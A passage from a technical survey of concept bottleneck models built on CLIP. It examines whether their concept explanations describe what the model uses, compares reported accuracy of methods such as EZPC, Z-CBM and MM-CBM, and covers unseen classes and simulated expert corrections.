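Every linear classifier on the embeddings has a counterpart on the concept scores that gives the same answer for every image. For a CLIP model whose embeddings have 512 entries, this requires 512 sufficiently different phrases, but they can mean anything.

For example, in the two-entry embeddings from the introduction, the photograph is (0.6, 0.8), "zebra" is (0.8, 0.6) and "tiger" is (1, 0). If the concept list consists of "piano" at (0.96, 0.28) and "tax return" at (−0.28, 0.96), the photograph scores 0.8 for "piano" and 0.6 for "tax return".

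| Class | Weight on "piano" | Weight on "tax return" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.936 | 0.352 | 0.75 + 0.21 = 0.96 |
| Tiger | 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.77 − 0.17 = 0.60 |

The totals are exactly CLIP's, and the model correctly identifies a zebra because of its pianos and tax returns.

The same problem applies to Z-CBM, because its 2,048 retrieved phrases far outnumber the 512 entries of the embedding they rebuild. If the rebuilt embedding leads to the right class, this confirms that the sum is close to the original, but not that the phrases with the largest weights describe the picture. Z-CBM retrieves phrases that are close to the image, so completely unrelated ones are unlikely to appear, but many of the 2,048 candidates are similar to a correct description and still wrong.

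Two papers from 2023 found that random text also works in practice. On eight datasets, Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, got almost the same classification accuracy with random words as with large sets of attributes written by a language model. Roth, Kim and colleagues, in *Waffling Around for Performance*, replaced the GPT-3 descriptors in Menon and Vondrick's method with random words and characters, and the improvement over plain CLIP was about the same. Capacity can't explain the second result, because that method trains no weights. Averaging several texts that contain the class name seems to help even when the rest of each text is meaningless.

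The capacity argument applies only when a model may use many concepts at once. If each class may have only five non-zero weights, random phrases will rarely imitate a good classifier. Srivastava and colleagues, who developed VLG-CBM, therefore compare methods by their accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of non-zero weights per class. Random phrases gain little from this test, so VLG-CBM's lead over earlier methods at about five concepts is better evidence that its concept names describe what the model uses than high accuracy with thousands of concepts would be. The poor accuracy of random vectors in the SpLiCE experiments also suggests that the choice of words matters when there are few of them.

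### What a short list leaves out

A common compromise is to let the model use hundreds of concepts but show the user only the top few. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They built a variant of Label-free CBM that recognises 200 activities. For one photograph of someone frying food, the model answered correctly, and the largest contributions came from "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed to that answer, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, it changed to "cooking", with "frying" second. The other 307 contributions were individually small and hard to interpret, but together they added up to about as much as the top eight.

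This is one image, and the paper doesn't report how often such changes occur. Small contributions do seem to matter more generally, judging by the accuracy figures. An ordinary classifier on the same embeddings reached 44.1% accuracy, and models in which about 800 concepts contributed on average came close to that. When a stricter penalty on the weights left 31 concepts, accuracy fell to about 12%. Keeping only the 30 highest concept scores for each image, and setting the rest to zero, gave 37.5%. Making the list of reasons both short and complete therefore lowers accuracy somewhat in this system, but far less with the second method than with the first.

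Tong and colleagues also tried to make their model less dependent on gender. They removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated most gender-related and retrained the classifier. To their surprise, the bias didn't decrease. They suspect that the retrained classifier picked up gender from the remaining concepts, whose names are unrelated to it. This is plausible given the algebra above. They had started with as many as 1,976 phrases, so the remaining ones were probably enough to recover the whole embedding, including whatever it encodes about gender. Setting the removed concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, did reduce the bias, but by at most about half a percentage point.

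### Whether a high score means that the concept is present

The cat's tail example suggests that CLIP may score a concept by what usually accompanies a class. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how serious this problem is on three datasets with annotated parts: birds, ImageNet objects, and monuments with features such as arches and domes. For each test, they chose a concept that belongs to one class but not another, then compared images of the first class with the concept visible, images of the first class without it, and images of the second class. They repeated each comparison ten times with random samples.

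| Dataset | Right class, concept visible | Right class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The first three numeric columns are average CLIP similarities, apparently multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the concept scored higher than images with it. For birds it is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

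On ImageNet, CLIP's average score for a part rises by 0.17 when the part is visible and by 4.36 when the image belongs to a class known for that part. Its score for "tail" therefore mostly measures whether the picture shows an animal known for its tail. Leakage in a jointly trained model has a different cause, because there the classifier's training pushes class information into the concept scores. In both cases, the reader sees a part named as evidence when the model has responded to the whole animal.

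The same paper proposes a remedy called CHILI. It starts from Gandelsman and colleagues' breakdown of a similarity by attention head and image patch. For each head, CHILI first smooths the map of contributions with a median filter, because a few patches in a vision transformer store information about the whole image and would otherwise mark meaningless locations. It then divides what remains into two parts:

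A = A(object) + A(context)

The object part comes from places where the concept is visible, and the context part from everything that only suggests it. A concept bottleneck model can use the object part alone, so a cat's face should no longer raise the score for "tail". Kazmierczak and colleagues report that their method outlines concepts and detects them in misleading surroundings better than competing methods, with a limited loss of class accuracy.

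In their comparison of attribute detectors, Panousis and Marcos also measured the chance that CLIP scores a photograph with a bird attribute above one without it. This was 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.57 for a larger one, where guessing would give 0.50. Detectors trained on human labels reached 0.88 and 0.86. CLIP did better on scene attributes, at 0.75 and 0.73, perhaps because those describe the whole picture.

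To compare complete models, they propose a measure called Clarity. Let S be the share of concepts that a model leaves unused for an image, P the share of its selected concepts that are present according to the annotations, and A its class accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Like H for seen and unseen classes, Clarity is low if any of the values it combines is low. Of the two equally accurate bird classifiers mentioned earlier, the one with human-trained detectors selected about 12 of the 312 attributes per photograph, roughly six of them correctly, and has a Clarity of 0.69. The one with CLIP's scores selected about 14, roughly three of them correctly, and has a Clarity of 0.40.

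Panousis and Marcos also ran several published methods with the 312 bird attributes as the concept list:

| Bird classifier | Class accuracy | Selected concepts that are present | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck with human labels | 61.7% | 65% | 0.63 |
| Human-trained detectors, concepts selected per image | 77.5% | 54% | 0.72 |
| CLIP's scores, concepts selected per image | 76.4% | 18% | 0.38 |
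| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 17% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 11% | 0.25 |

In two example photographs from the paper, annotators marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes as present. If these are typical, random selection would be right about 9% of the time, and Post-hoc CBM's concepts are hardly better. The test is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which, as Panousis and Marcos acknowledge, were designed for long lists of generated phrases. But a restricted list doesn't force a model to select absent attributes, and the ordinary bottleneck used the same list.

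These results also show that fixing the number of effective concepts does not ensure that the concepts are correct. The models with CLIP's scores use few concepts per image and classify well, but more than four fifths of their concepts are wrong. Training can find a small set of scores that separates the species even if the scores measure something other than what their names describe.

Yamaguchi and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for CLIP. They gave Z-CBM the same 312 attributes as its concept bank and compared its concepts with the annotations. Without any training on birds, Z-CBM reached a concept accuracy of 60.49%, while a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels reached 71.61%. CDM, which trains a classifier on CLIP's scores, reached 45.61%.

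This is hard to reconcile with near-random scores for the same attributes. The regression may help because it considers all the phrases together. Once "red breast" accounts for the red in an embedding, "red belly" adds little and gets a small weight. The measure may matter too. On a plain count of correct yes-or-no answers, a model that called every attribute absent would be right about 90% of the time. Even the human-labelled model scores well below that, so the figures probably measure something else. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán warn against such counts because always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.869 on their sheep, above their trained model's 0.801, although their model was much better at finding the rare signs of pain.

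Z-CBM normally chooses from five million phrases that have no annotations, so Yamaguchi and colleagues had SigLIP rate how well each image matched its top ten concepts. Over 12 datasets, Z-CBM's average rating was 0.63, and the three trained methods averaged between 0.54 and 0.57. But SigLIP learned from captioned pictures much as CLIP did, so it may also give high ratings to parts that a class usually has but the photograph doesn't show. Of Z-CBM's top concepts, 85% were also important in Label-free CBM. This agreement is weak support because so few of that model's concepts were present in the bird photographs.

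### Removing concepts from a prediction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether Z-CBM's answers depend on its concepts. They deleted phrases from its explanations of bird photographs, in different orders. Accuracy fell fastest when they deleted the phrases with the largest weights first, and slowly but steadily when they started with the smallest. They infer that Z-CBM selects important concepts and relies on them.

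A deletion test shows that Z-CBM uses the phrases, which was hardly in doubt because it computes its answer from their weighted sum. The test doesn't check whether the phrases describe what the model uses. In the example with pianos and tax returns, deleting "tax return" leaves zebra with a score of 0.75 and tiger with 0.77, so the answer changes to tiger, and the test would show that the model depends on tax returns to recognise zebras.

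Ozdemir and colleagues ran a similar test of EZPC on 5,000 ImageNet-100 predictions. They removed the concepts with the largest contributions and recorded how far the class's total fell and how often the answer changed.

| Concepts removed | Average drop in the total | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
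| 10 at random | close to 0 | 1.4% |

They take the gap between 16.9% and 1.4% as evidence that CLIP causally uses these concepts when it decides. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because EZPC's total is a sum and the top ten concepts are by definition its ten largest terms. Removing them will change the total more than removing ten random terms, whatever the concepts are called. As the algebra for EZPC showed, someone could shuffle all 4,751 names without changing any total. The test would still return 16.9% and 1.4%, but it could now count "a radiator cap" among the concepts that cause CLIP to label an image an indigo bunting.

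EZPC displays ten reasons for an answer, but 83% of answers stay the same when all ten are removed. A user who rejects every reason would therefore usually get the same answer again.

Defenders of EZPC can fairly reply that good evidence is often redundant. People can recognise a zebra from its shape when they can't see its stripes, and the concept list contains many near-synonyms, such as "a blue body" and "a vibrant blue color", so removing one leaves the others in place. A better experiment could test this by removing whole groups of related phrases, such as everything about blue. If most answers still stayed the same, the displayed concepts would be a poor account of the decision. If most changed, the top ten would be a reasonable sample of the evidence, although the user would need to know that it is only a sample.

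The size of the average drop, 0.226, complicates both readings. CLIP's similarities with the leading classes usually differ by only a few hundredths, and EZPC learns to reproduce those differences. Lowering only the winning class's total by 0.226 should therefore have changed nearly every answer, so the removal must have lowered the rival classes' totals by similar amounts. The paper's formula chooses the top concepts separately for each class, so each class may have lost its own top ten. In that case, the 16.9% doesn't measure what happens when a user removes ten particular concepts from the model.

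The experiment removes the concepts from EZPC's formula and leaves CLIP unchanged, so it doesn't by itself show that CLIP uses them. The two systems choose the same class for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100, 84.0% on birds, 80.3% on CIFAR-100, 79.9% on scenes and 72.4% on the full ImageNet. For more than a quarter of the images in the full ImageNet, EZPC therefore explains an answer that CLIP didn't give. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on large datasets to classes with similar meanings, which would make many of the disagreements minor.

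They also report very small divergences between the two sets of class probabilities, at most 0.00008. That figure is less reassuring than the agreement rates because EZPC's softmax has no temperature, so two sets of probabilities can be almost identical and still rank different classes first. A developer could handle disagreements by running both systems and showing EZPC's concepts only when the answers match. Even perfect agreement would not show whether the names are right, because it too would be unchanged if the names were shuffled.

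### Whether each direction matches its name

Training moves the columns of EZPC's matrix away from the text embeddings they start from. Ozdemir and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.651 between a trained column and the embedding of its own name, with a range from 0.559 to 0.822. They conclude that the columns keep their meaning and that training only refines them.

A similarity of 0.65 between a trained column and its name is below the 0.692 average for two different names on this list, although it would be high for unrelated vectors in most spaces. The trained column for "stripes" is therefore no closer to the word "stripes" than an arbitrary other phrase on the list is. Showing that a column still corresponds to its name would require comparing it with the other names too, which the paper doesn't report.

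The published figures do allow a rough bound. Let aⱼ be a trained column, φⱼ the embedding of its name, and ā and φ̄ the averages over all concepts. Then

average of aⱼ · φⱼ = ā · φ̄ + average of (aⱼ − ā) · (φⱼ − φ̄)

The left side is 0.651. With thousands of concepts, ā · φ̄ is nearly equal to the missing number, the average similarity between a column and the names of other concepts. Two trained columns have an average similarity of 0.746, so the squared length of ā is about 0.746. The squared length of φ̄ is about 0.692, so ā · φ̄ can't exceed √(0.746 × 0.692), or 0.72. The last term can't exceed √(0.254 × 0.308), or 0.28, so ā · φ̄ must be at least 0.651 − 0.28, or 0.37.

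The reported statistics are compatible with both 0.37 and 0.72. At 0.37, each column would be much closer to its own name than to the other names, while at 0.72 it would on average be further from its own name than from a random one.

Other evidence suggests that the names fit at least some concepts. When Ozdemir and colleagues retrieved the nine images with the highest score for a concept, they got pictures with a lot of red for "a red background", birds for "large wings" and architecture for "large buildings". The concepts for the indigo bunting were mostly about blue and small birds, which would be unlikely if training had scrambled the columns. But the list for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs) along with "a red head".

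They also checked which part of a picture produces a concept score. For photographs of indigo buntings, they mapped the score for "a blue-gray body" and compared the map with outlines of the bird. The strongest point was on the bird in 96.7% of photographs, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which the species doesn't have. This shows that the score responds to the bird rather than the background, but not necessarily to the body's colour, since a detector for "bird" or "indigo bunting" would give the same result. A more demanding test would map two concepts found on different parts of the same bird, such as a dark beak and a blue belly, and check whether each map is strongest on the right part.

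As an easy first step towards a decision, one can rank all 4,751 names by their similarity to each trained column and count how often the column's own name comes first or close to first. This test needs no images and would give a definite answer where the bound above gives only a limit. If the columns fail, the names in the explanations no longer match them. Passing would not show that the model detects the named concepts, because each column would still point to a text embedding, and the experiments with birds and monuments show that a text embedding can respond to the class when the named part is missing.

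A second test would repeat those experiments with EZPC's scores, comparing photographs of one species with and without the concept in view. Panousis and Marcos suggest going further by using an image generator to alter a single feature. If only a zebra's stripes were painted over, the score for "stripes" should fall, the score for "hooves" should stay about the same, and zebra's lead over horse should shrink by roughly the amount assigned to stripes in the explanation. Running the same test with shuffled names would show how much of the success comes from the names. The results so far suggest that concepts for colours and whole scenes would do fairly well, and concepts for small parts such as tails would do badly.

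## How much accuracy the concepts cost, and what counts as an unseen class

Even an explanation that names the right concepts is of little use if the model producing it makes far more mistakes than CLIP. Published estimates of this loss of accuracy disagree. The Z-CBM paper reports that Z-CBM recognises birds as accurately as CLIP does, while the EZPC paper reports that Z-CBM is less than half as accurate as CLIP on the same task.

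### Conflicting results for Z-CBM

Ozdemir and colleagues compared CLIP, EZPC, Z-CBM and SpLiCE on five datasets, all with the same small CLIP model, RN50. They marked 80% of the classes in each dataset as seen, trained EZPC's matrix on those alone, and let every method choose among all the classes. The table gives the harmonic mean H, followed by how many percentage points EZPC fell below CLIP on each group of classes.

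| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC's loss, seen classes | EZPC's loss, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Birds | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

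EZPC loses about as much accuracy on seen classes as on unseen ones. The older attribute methods assigned almost every unseen animal to a seen class. EZPC avoids this fault, probably because it learns to copy CLIP's probabilities and never trains on class labels.

EZPC's overall loss is small except on the full ImageNet, where the harmonic mean (H) falls by about a tenth. Ozdemir and colleagues say in their conference slides that EZPC is within 1% of CLIP's H, but this is roughly true only of the other four datasets. They attribute the larger loss on ImageNet to the difficulty of such a big dataset.

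The method's algebra suggests a more specific reason. EZPC reproduces CLIP exactly if A Aᵀ is the identity matrix, but with 100 classes, A Aᵀ only has to act like the identity along the 100 or fewer directions that the class names span. A thousand names can span nearly all of the 1,024 directions in RN50's embeddings, while the matching loss keeps the columns of A close to the embeddings of concept phrases, which mostly point the same way. A larger λ would probably recover some of the accuracy, as it did on ImageNet-100, but the concept names would then fit less well. A stronger CLIP-style model also reduces the loss in H, which on ImageNet-100 falls from 1.1 points with RN50 to 0.2 with a large SigLIP model.

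Z-CBM does worse than EZPC on every dataset except scenes, and its result on birds is very poor. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who developed it, report something quite different. Over 12 datasets, its average accuracy was 54.28%, slightly above the 53.73% of CLIP alone. On birds the two were nearly equal, at 51.75% and 51.80%. On ImageNet, Z-CBM gained a little with the smaller models and lost a little with two of the largest:

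| Model (ImageNet accuracy) | Alone | With Z-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.88% | 62.70% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.87% | 73.19% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.20% | 77.81% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 79.03% | 78.27% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 83.85% | 83.40% |

The results for two of the 12 datasets look wrong. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, CLIP and Z-CBM both score about 25%, although a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reaches 95.70%. Perhaps the class names were matched to the wrong labels. On the food dataset, Z-CBM's 82.44% may be a misprint for about 79.5%. Z-CBM's printed figures average 54.52% across the 12 datasets, and the lower value would bring that to the stated average of 54.28%. Neither problem affects the finding that Z-CBM and CLIP are about equally accurate.

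The choice of test can't explain the disagreement. Z-CBM trains nothing, so the split into seen and unseen classes makes no difference to it, and H is close to its ordinary accuracy. Several other differences might matter:

- **The CLIP model.** Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly used ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 entries. RN50's have 1,024, which are harder to rebuild from 2,048 phrases. But embeddings from ViT-H/14 are just as long, and Z-CBM lost almost nothing there.
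- **The concept bank.** Ozdemir and colleagues do not specify which phrases they gave Z-CBM. When Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the bank from 5 million phrases to the 45,000 from one caption collection, accuracy on birds fell to 46.70%.
- **The settings.** Ozdemir and colleagues ran the published code for Z-CBM and SpLiCE with its default settings, but chose a different λ for their own method on birds and scenes because it gave better results.
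- **The people running the test.** Each group measured its own method against competitors and had less reason to get the best out of the competitors.

A smaller concept bank best fits the pattern. In the experiment with 45,000 phrases, accuracy fell more on birds than on any other dataset, while on scenes it fell by less than a point and stayed above CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues also found a huge loss on birds and almost none on scenes. But the smaller bank lowered Z-CBM's accuracy on birds by 5 points, and the loss to be explained is 28 points, so something else must be involved. No independent group seems to have rerun Z-CBM under both sets of conditions. Until someone does, its loss on birds could be anywhere between nothing and more than half of CLIP's accuracy.

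SpLiCE's low figures are easier to accept. Bhalla and colleagues describe its accuracy as close to CLIP's, but this depends on how many words it may use per image, and they recommend 10 to 30. Few of the one- and two-word phrases in its vocabulary distinguish one sparrow species from another. Peirone and colleagues also found that SpLiCE preserves CLIP's predictions poorly. In Ozdemir and colleagues' test, its H on ImageNet is 57% of CLIP's.

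### Unseen by the concept map, the concept bank or CLIP

The okapi can be new to such a system in three ways. The developers may have fitted the map from embeddings to concepts without using okapis. They may have drawn up the concept bank without asking anyone to describe an okapi. Or CLIP's training data may have included no okapis. A good result on one kind of unseen class doesn't guarantee one on the others.

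In the comparison on five datasets, the unseen classes are new to EZPC's map but not to its concept bank. GPT-3 wrote the concept phrases from each dataset's full list of class names, including the 20% that Ozdemir and colleagues later marked as unseen. If the okapi were one of these, the bank would already contain a description of it. Some phrases include a class name, such as "a pack of dholes", which appeared in the explanation for the cardinal. The dhole, a wild dog, is one of ImageNet's classes.

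A concept bank written for the test classes can do worse than a general-purpose one, though. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave Z-CBM the GPT-3 phrases for ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet was 59.18%, lower than with any of their general-purpose banks. The GPT-3 list has only about 4,000 phrases, and its small size seems to hurt Z-CBM more than its relevance helps.

In a stricter test, Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on ImageNet-100, using only the phrases written for ImageNet, and applied it to CIFAR-100 and the bird photographs without further training. Every class in each new dataset counts as "unseen".

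| New dataset | Model | Unseen accuracy, choosing among unseen classes | Unseen accuracy, choosing among all classes | Seen accuracy, choosing among all classes | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 0.387 | 0.266 | 0.663 | 0.380 |
| CIFAR-100 | EZPC | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.659 | 0.409 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.471 | 0.458 | 0.617 | 0.526 |
| Birds | EZPC | 0.461 | 0.448 | 0.607 | 0.515 |

On birds, EZPC loses about one percentage point in every column, even though GPT-3 didn't write this concept bank for the 200 species. This is the best evidence that the method can handle classes its bank was not designed for. The bank and the species aren't fully separate, because ImageNet contains many birds, including some of the 200 species, such as the indigo bunting.

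On CIFAR-100, EZPC has a higher H than CLIP. It recognises fewer images than CLIP when only CIFAR-100's classes are available, but assigns fewer of them to ImageNet-100 classes when those are added. The higher H therefore does not clearly show that the concepts improve recognition. The map may only have made ImageNet-100 names less likely to be chosen relative to CIFAR-100 names.

### A concept map trained on captions

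Shi and colleagues did more to keep the test classes out of the concept bank. Their model, MM-CBM, adds one trained layer after CLIP's image encoder and another after its text encoder. Each layer scores all 15,000 words and phrases in SpLiCE's vocabulary, which comes from general captions. Shi and colleagues trained the layers once on CC12M, about 12 million captioned pictures from the web, and used them unchanged on seven other datasets.

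Training combines three targets. An object detector called OWLv2 provides yes-or-no labels for the concepts visible in each picture. A separate language model measures how closely each text is related to each concept. The third target is to match pictures with their texts. At test time, a new class name passes through the text layer and becomes a row of concept weights. If I is the image's list of concept scores and T the list for the class name, the class's score is, up to a constant factor,

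Σⱼ Iⱼ⁺ Tⱼ⁺ / (‖I⁺‖ ‖T⁺‖)

where the plus sign means that negative scores are set to zero. Unlike in EZPC, a concept that fits neither the image nor the class therefore can't count in favour of the class.

Shi and colleagues compared MM-CBM with CLIP and with two methods that use concepts written for the test classes. One is LaBo without its usual training on labelled images, a setup Yang and colleagues had not tried. The other is ALBM, a 2025 method that organises each class's concepts by attribute.

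| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CLIP | MM-CBM | ALBM | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| Birds | 62.3 | 36.3 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| Food | 92.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 54.0 |
| Pets | 93.5 | 76.6 | 35.9 | 13.9 |
| Textures | 55.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet | 75.3 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 37.8 |

MM-CBM loses 1 to 2 points on CIFAR's broad classes, 17 on breeds of cat and dog, and 26 on birds. Shi and colleagues suspect that the general vocabulary has too few attributes that distinguish birds. When they used phrases written for the 200 species and trained on labelled bird photographs, MM-CBM reached 75.0%, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. This gap is much smaller, but they changed both the vocabulary and the training, so either could explain the improvement.

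EZPC lost only one point on birds with a concept bank that GPT-3 hadn't written for birds, so a general vocabulary can't fully explain MM-CBM's larger loss. EZPC's columns only have to stay near a text embedding, and training can otherwise adjust them to copy CLIP, while MM-CBM's scores also have to match what a detector finds in each picture. MM-CBM's larger loss may partly come from tying concept names more closely to visible things. Comparing the two methods' concept scores with human annotations of the same photographs would test this. Full explanations from the zero-shot version of MM-CBM can be long because it adds up all of its positive concepts, whereas the trained version uses only five per decision.

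Sparse embeddings don't have to reduce accuracy. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a CLIP model trained from the start to keep most entries of its embeddings at zero. The model beat an otherwise similar dense one by an average of 0.5 points on six standard zero-shot tests and 0.7 points on six with closely related classes, but it was worse at matching pictures with captions. MM-CBM was also worse than CLIP at matching, ranking a correct caption first for 71.7% of the pictures in one collection, compared with 85.3% for CLIP. Sparsity alone also doesn't make clear what the nonzero entries mean, and most of the methods here lose accuracy when they tie those entries to names.

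Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, report no loss of accuracy. Their method, PCBM-ReD, averaged 69.73% across 11 datasets without training on class labels, compared with 69.69% for CLIP. It looks for recurring directions in the embeddings of the target dataset's training images, and a language model that accepts images then suggests names for them. The method picks phrases from these names one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the reconstruction of the images, and then rebuilds each test image from the chosen phrases.

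This counts as zero-shot under the usual definition, since the classifier receives no labelled photographs. But a user would first have to collect unlabelled photographs of okapis and the other candidate classes, which removes much of the benefit of zero-shot recognition when a class is rare. PCBM-ReD's accuracy also stays within 0.3 points of CLIP's on every dataset, which suggests that its phrases rebuild the embeddings almost perfectly. As in the example with pianos and tax returns, that can happen even when the phrases have nothing to do with the picture.

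*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses "zero-shot" in yet another way, for new concepts instead of new classes, so a model described as zero-shot can't necessarily recognise an unseen class such as the okapi.

### What CLIP had already encountered

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pictures using 500,000 search terms. These included common words from Wikipedia, frequent word pairs, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and every WordNet synset not already on the list. A synset is a set of words with the same meaning, and WordNet is a database of English organized into these sets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are also WordNet synsets, so the search covered all of them, including the 200 that count as unseen in the test of EZPC.

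Radford and colleagues deliberately looked for pictures of these classes, so a zero-shot result on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well CLIP recognizes objects it has never encountered. CLIP may not have trained on many pictures of every class, though. The 400 million pairs average only 800 for each of the 500,000 search terms, far below the limit of 20,000, and some terms may have produced very few. The pictures also came with ordinary text instead of class labels.

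The number of examples matters a great deal. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares models' accuracy on a concept with how often that concept appears in their training data. ("Concept" here includes the classes themselves.) Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency n:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

Suppose b is 5 percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 then adds 5 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 5. The formula doesn't cover concepts that never appear, since zero has no logarithm, but a separate count in the paper shows clearly lower accuracy on these. This is a correlation, and common things may also be easier to recognise for other reasons, but it suggests that accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on rare species.

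Expressing CLIP's predictions in concepts doesn't solve this problem. Z-CBM, SpLiCE, EZPC and MM-CBM all get a class's concept weights from CLIP's embedding of the class name. If the text encoder has learned nothing about the word "okapi", even a perfect list of concepts for the photograph won't lead to the right answer. Someone who knows the animal can type a description instead of the name, much as Lampert and colleagues used lists of attributes.

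In a small test by Menon and Vondrick, CLIP could find Wordle by its description but not by its name. The game became popular only after CLIP was trained, whereas all the datasets in the comparisons above are older than CLIP. A similar test of the newer concept methods could use products or events from after a model's training, first with their names and then with descriptions. If the descriptions worked much better, the methods' weakness would be handling unfamiliar names, not recognizing concepts.

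### Skin lesions and satellite images

Captions on the web mention zebras far more often than they distinguish one kind of skin lesion from another. The next table compares zero-shot and trained methods on three sets of specialist images. The first two columns come from Gong and colleagues and use a larger CLIP model, and the third comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues. The ranges cover several concept methods trained on labelled images.

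| Accuracy (%) | Skin lesions | Satellite images (RESISC) | Satellite images (EuroSAT, ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 58.2 | 64.9 | 35.5 |
| Zero-shot concept method | 58.5 (PCBM-ReD) | 64.9 (PCBM-ReD) | 36.1 (Z-CBM) |
| Concepts with a trained label classifier | 75.7–81.4 | 91.2–93.3 | 88.2–92.2 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP, no concepts | 83.2 | 95.0 | 93.0 |

In these results, adding concepts to a trained classifier lowers accuracy by at most about 8 points, while using no labelled images lowers it by 25 to 57 points. The zero-shot concept methods match CLIP, but CLIP isn't accurate enough. About two thirds of the images in the full skin lesion collection show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" might well beat the 58%. Newer models have reduced the problem for satellite images, where SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder reach about 76% without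 labelled examples.

These comparisons don't include a bottleneck trained on human concept labels. The closest evidence is Koh and colleagues' knee study, in which such a bottleneck graded x-rays at least as accurately as an ordinary network. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether a hospital could do without the concept labels, because a model can be just as accurate when most of its concept scores are wrong, as happened in the study of sheep.

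For a hospital with a fixed grading scale and specialists who can label the findings, a bottleneck trained on those labels is therefore the best choice. Being able to add classes matters little there, because the scale rarely changes. For a fixed set of land-use classes with plenty of labelled satellite images but no concept labels, a classifier trained on CLIP's concept scores loses only a few points of accuracy. Its explanations need checking against the images before anyone relies on them.

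An online shop whose list of everyday products changes every week is better suited to CLIP or EZPC. EZPC loses about one point of accuracy with a few hundred classes and about five with a thousand. For a product that CLIP has never encountered, the shop can try a written description or collect a few labelled photographs.

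## Can people correct the model through its concepts?

A hospital that gives up some accuracy for readable concepts expects to be able to correct the model. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur, for example, should be able to correct that score and get a better grade. For this to work, correct scores have to lead to better answers, people have to notice which scores are wrong, and they have to make better decisions this way than they would alone or with only the model's answer. Researchers can simulate the first condition with labels they already have, and these simulations are by far the most common kind of evidence.

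### Simulated corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections using the concept labels in their test data. For each knee x-ray, they replaced the ten predicted scores one after another with the radiologist's labels, in an order fixed beforehand on separate x-rays. The label classifier recomputed the grade after each replacement. Replacing the first two scores reduced the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

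The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best once all ten scores were replaced. Its label classifier was the only one that had learned from human labels, the kind of input that corrections supply. After ten corrections, the model is in effect the concept oracle of Margeloiu and colleagues, which had an error of 0.16.

Corrections don't always help. In a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept labels, corrections slightly increased the error. They also helped less when a single linear layer replaced the three-layer label classifier, although both versions had similar accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. Good class and concept accuracy therefore don't guarantee that corrections will work well.

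The knee labels may also make the simulation overstate how much corrections help. Radiologists never assessed many of the findings marked as absent, so a "correction" to absent can give the model information about the grade that no radiologist read from the x-ray.

Correcting concepts in the bird models requires an extra step, because the sequential and joint label classifiers take unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no finite score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set a present concept's score to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training images, and an absent concept's score to the 5th. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour sets "red wing", "black wing" and the other wing-colour concepts. They didn't correct concepts for parts that the photograph didn't show.

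Accuracy rose substantially only after several groups of corrections, and the independent model again gained the most. A joint model whose label classifier received probabilities was easier to correct, but its error rate before correction was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

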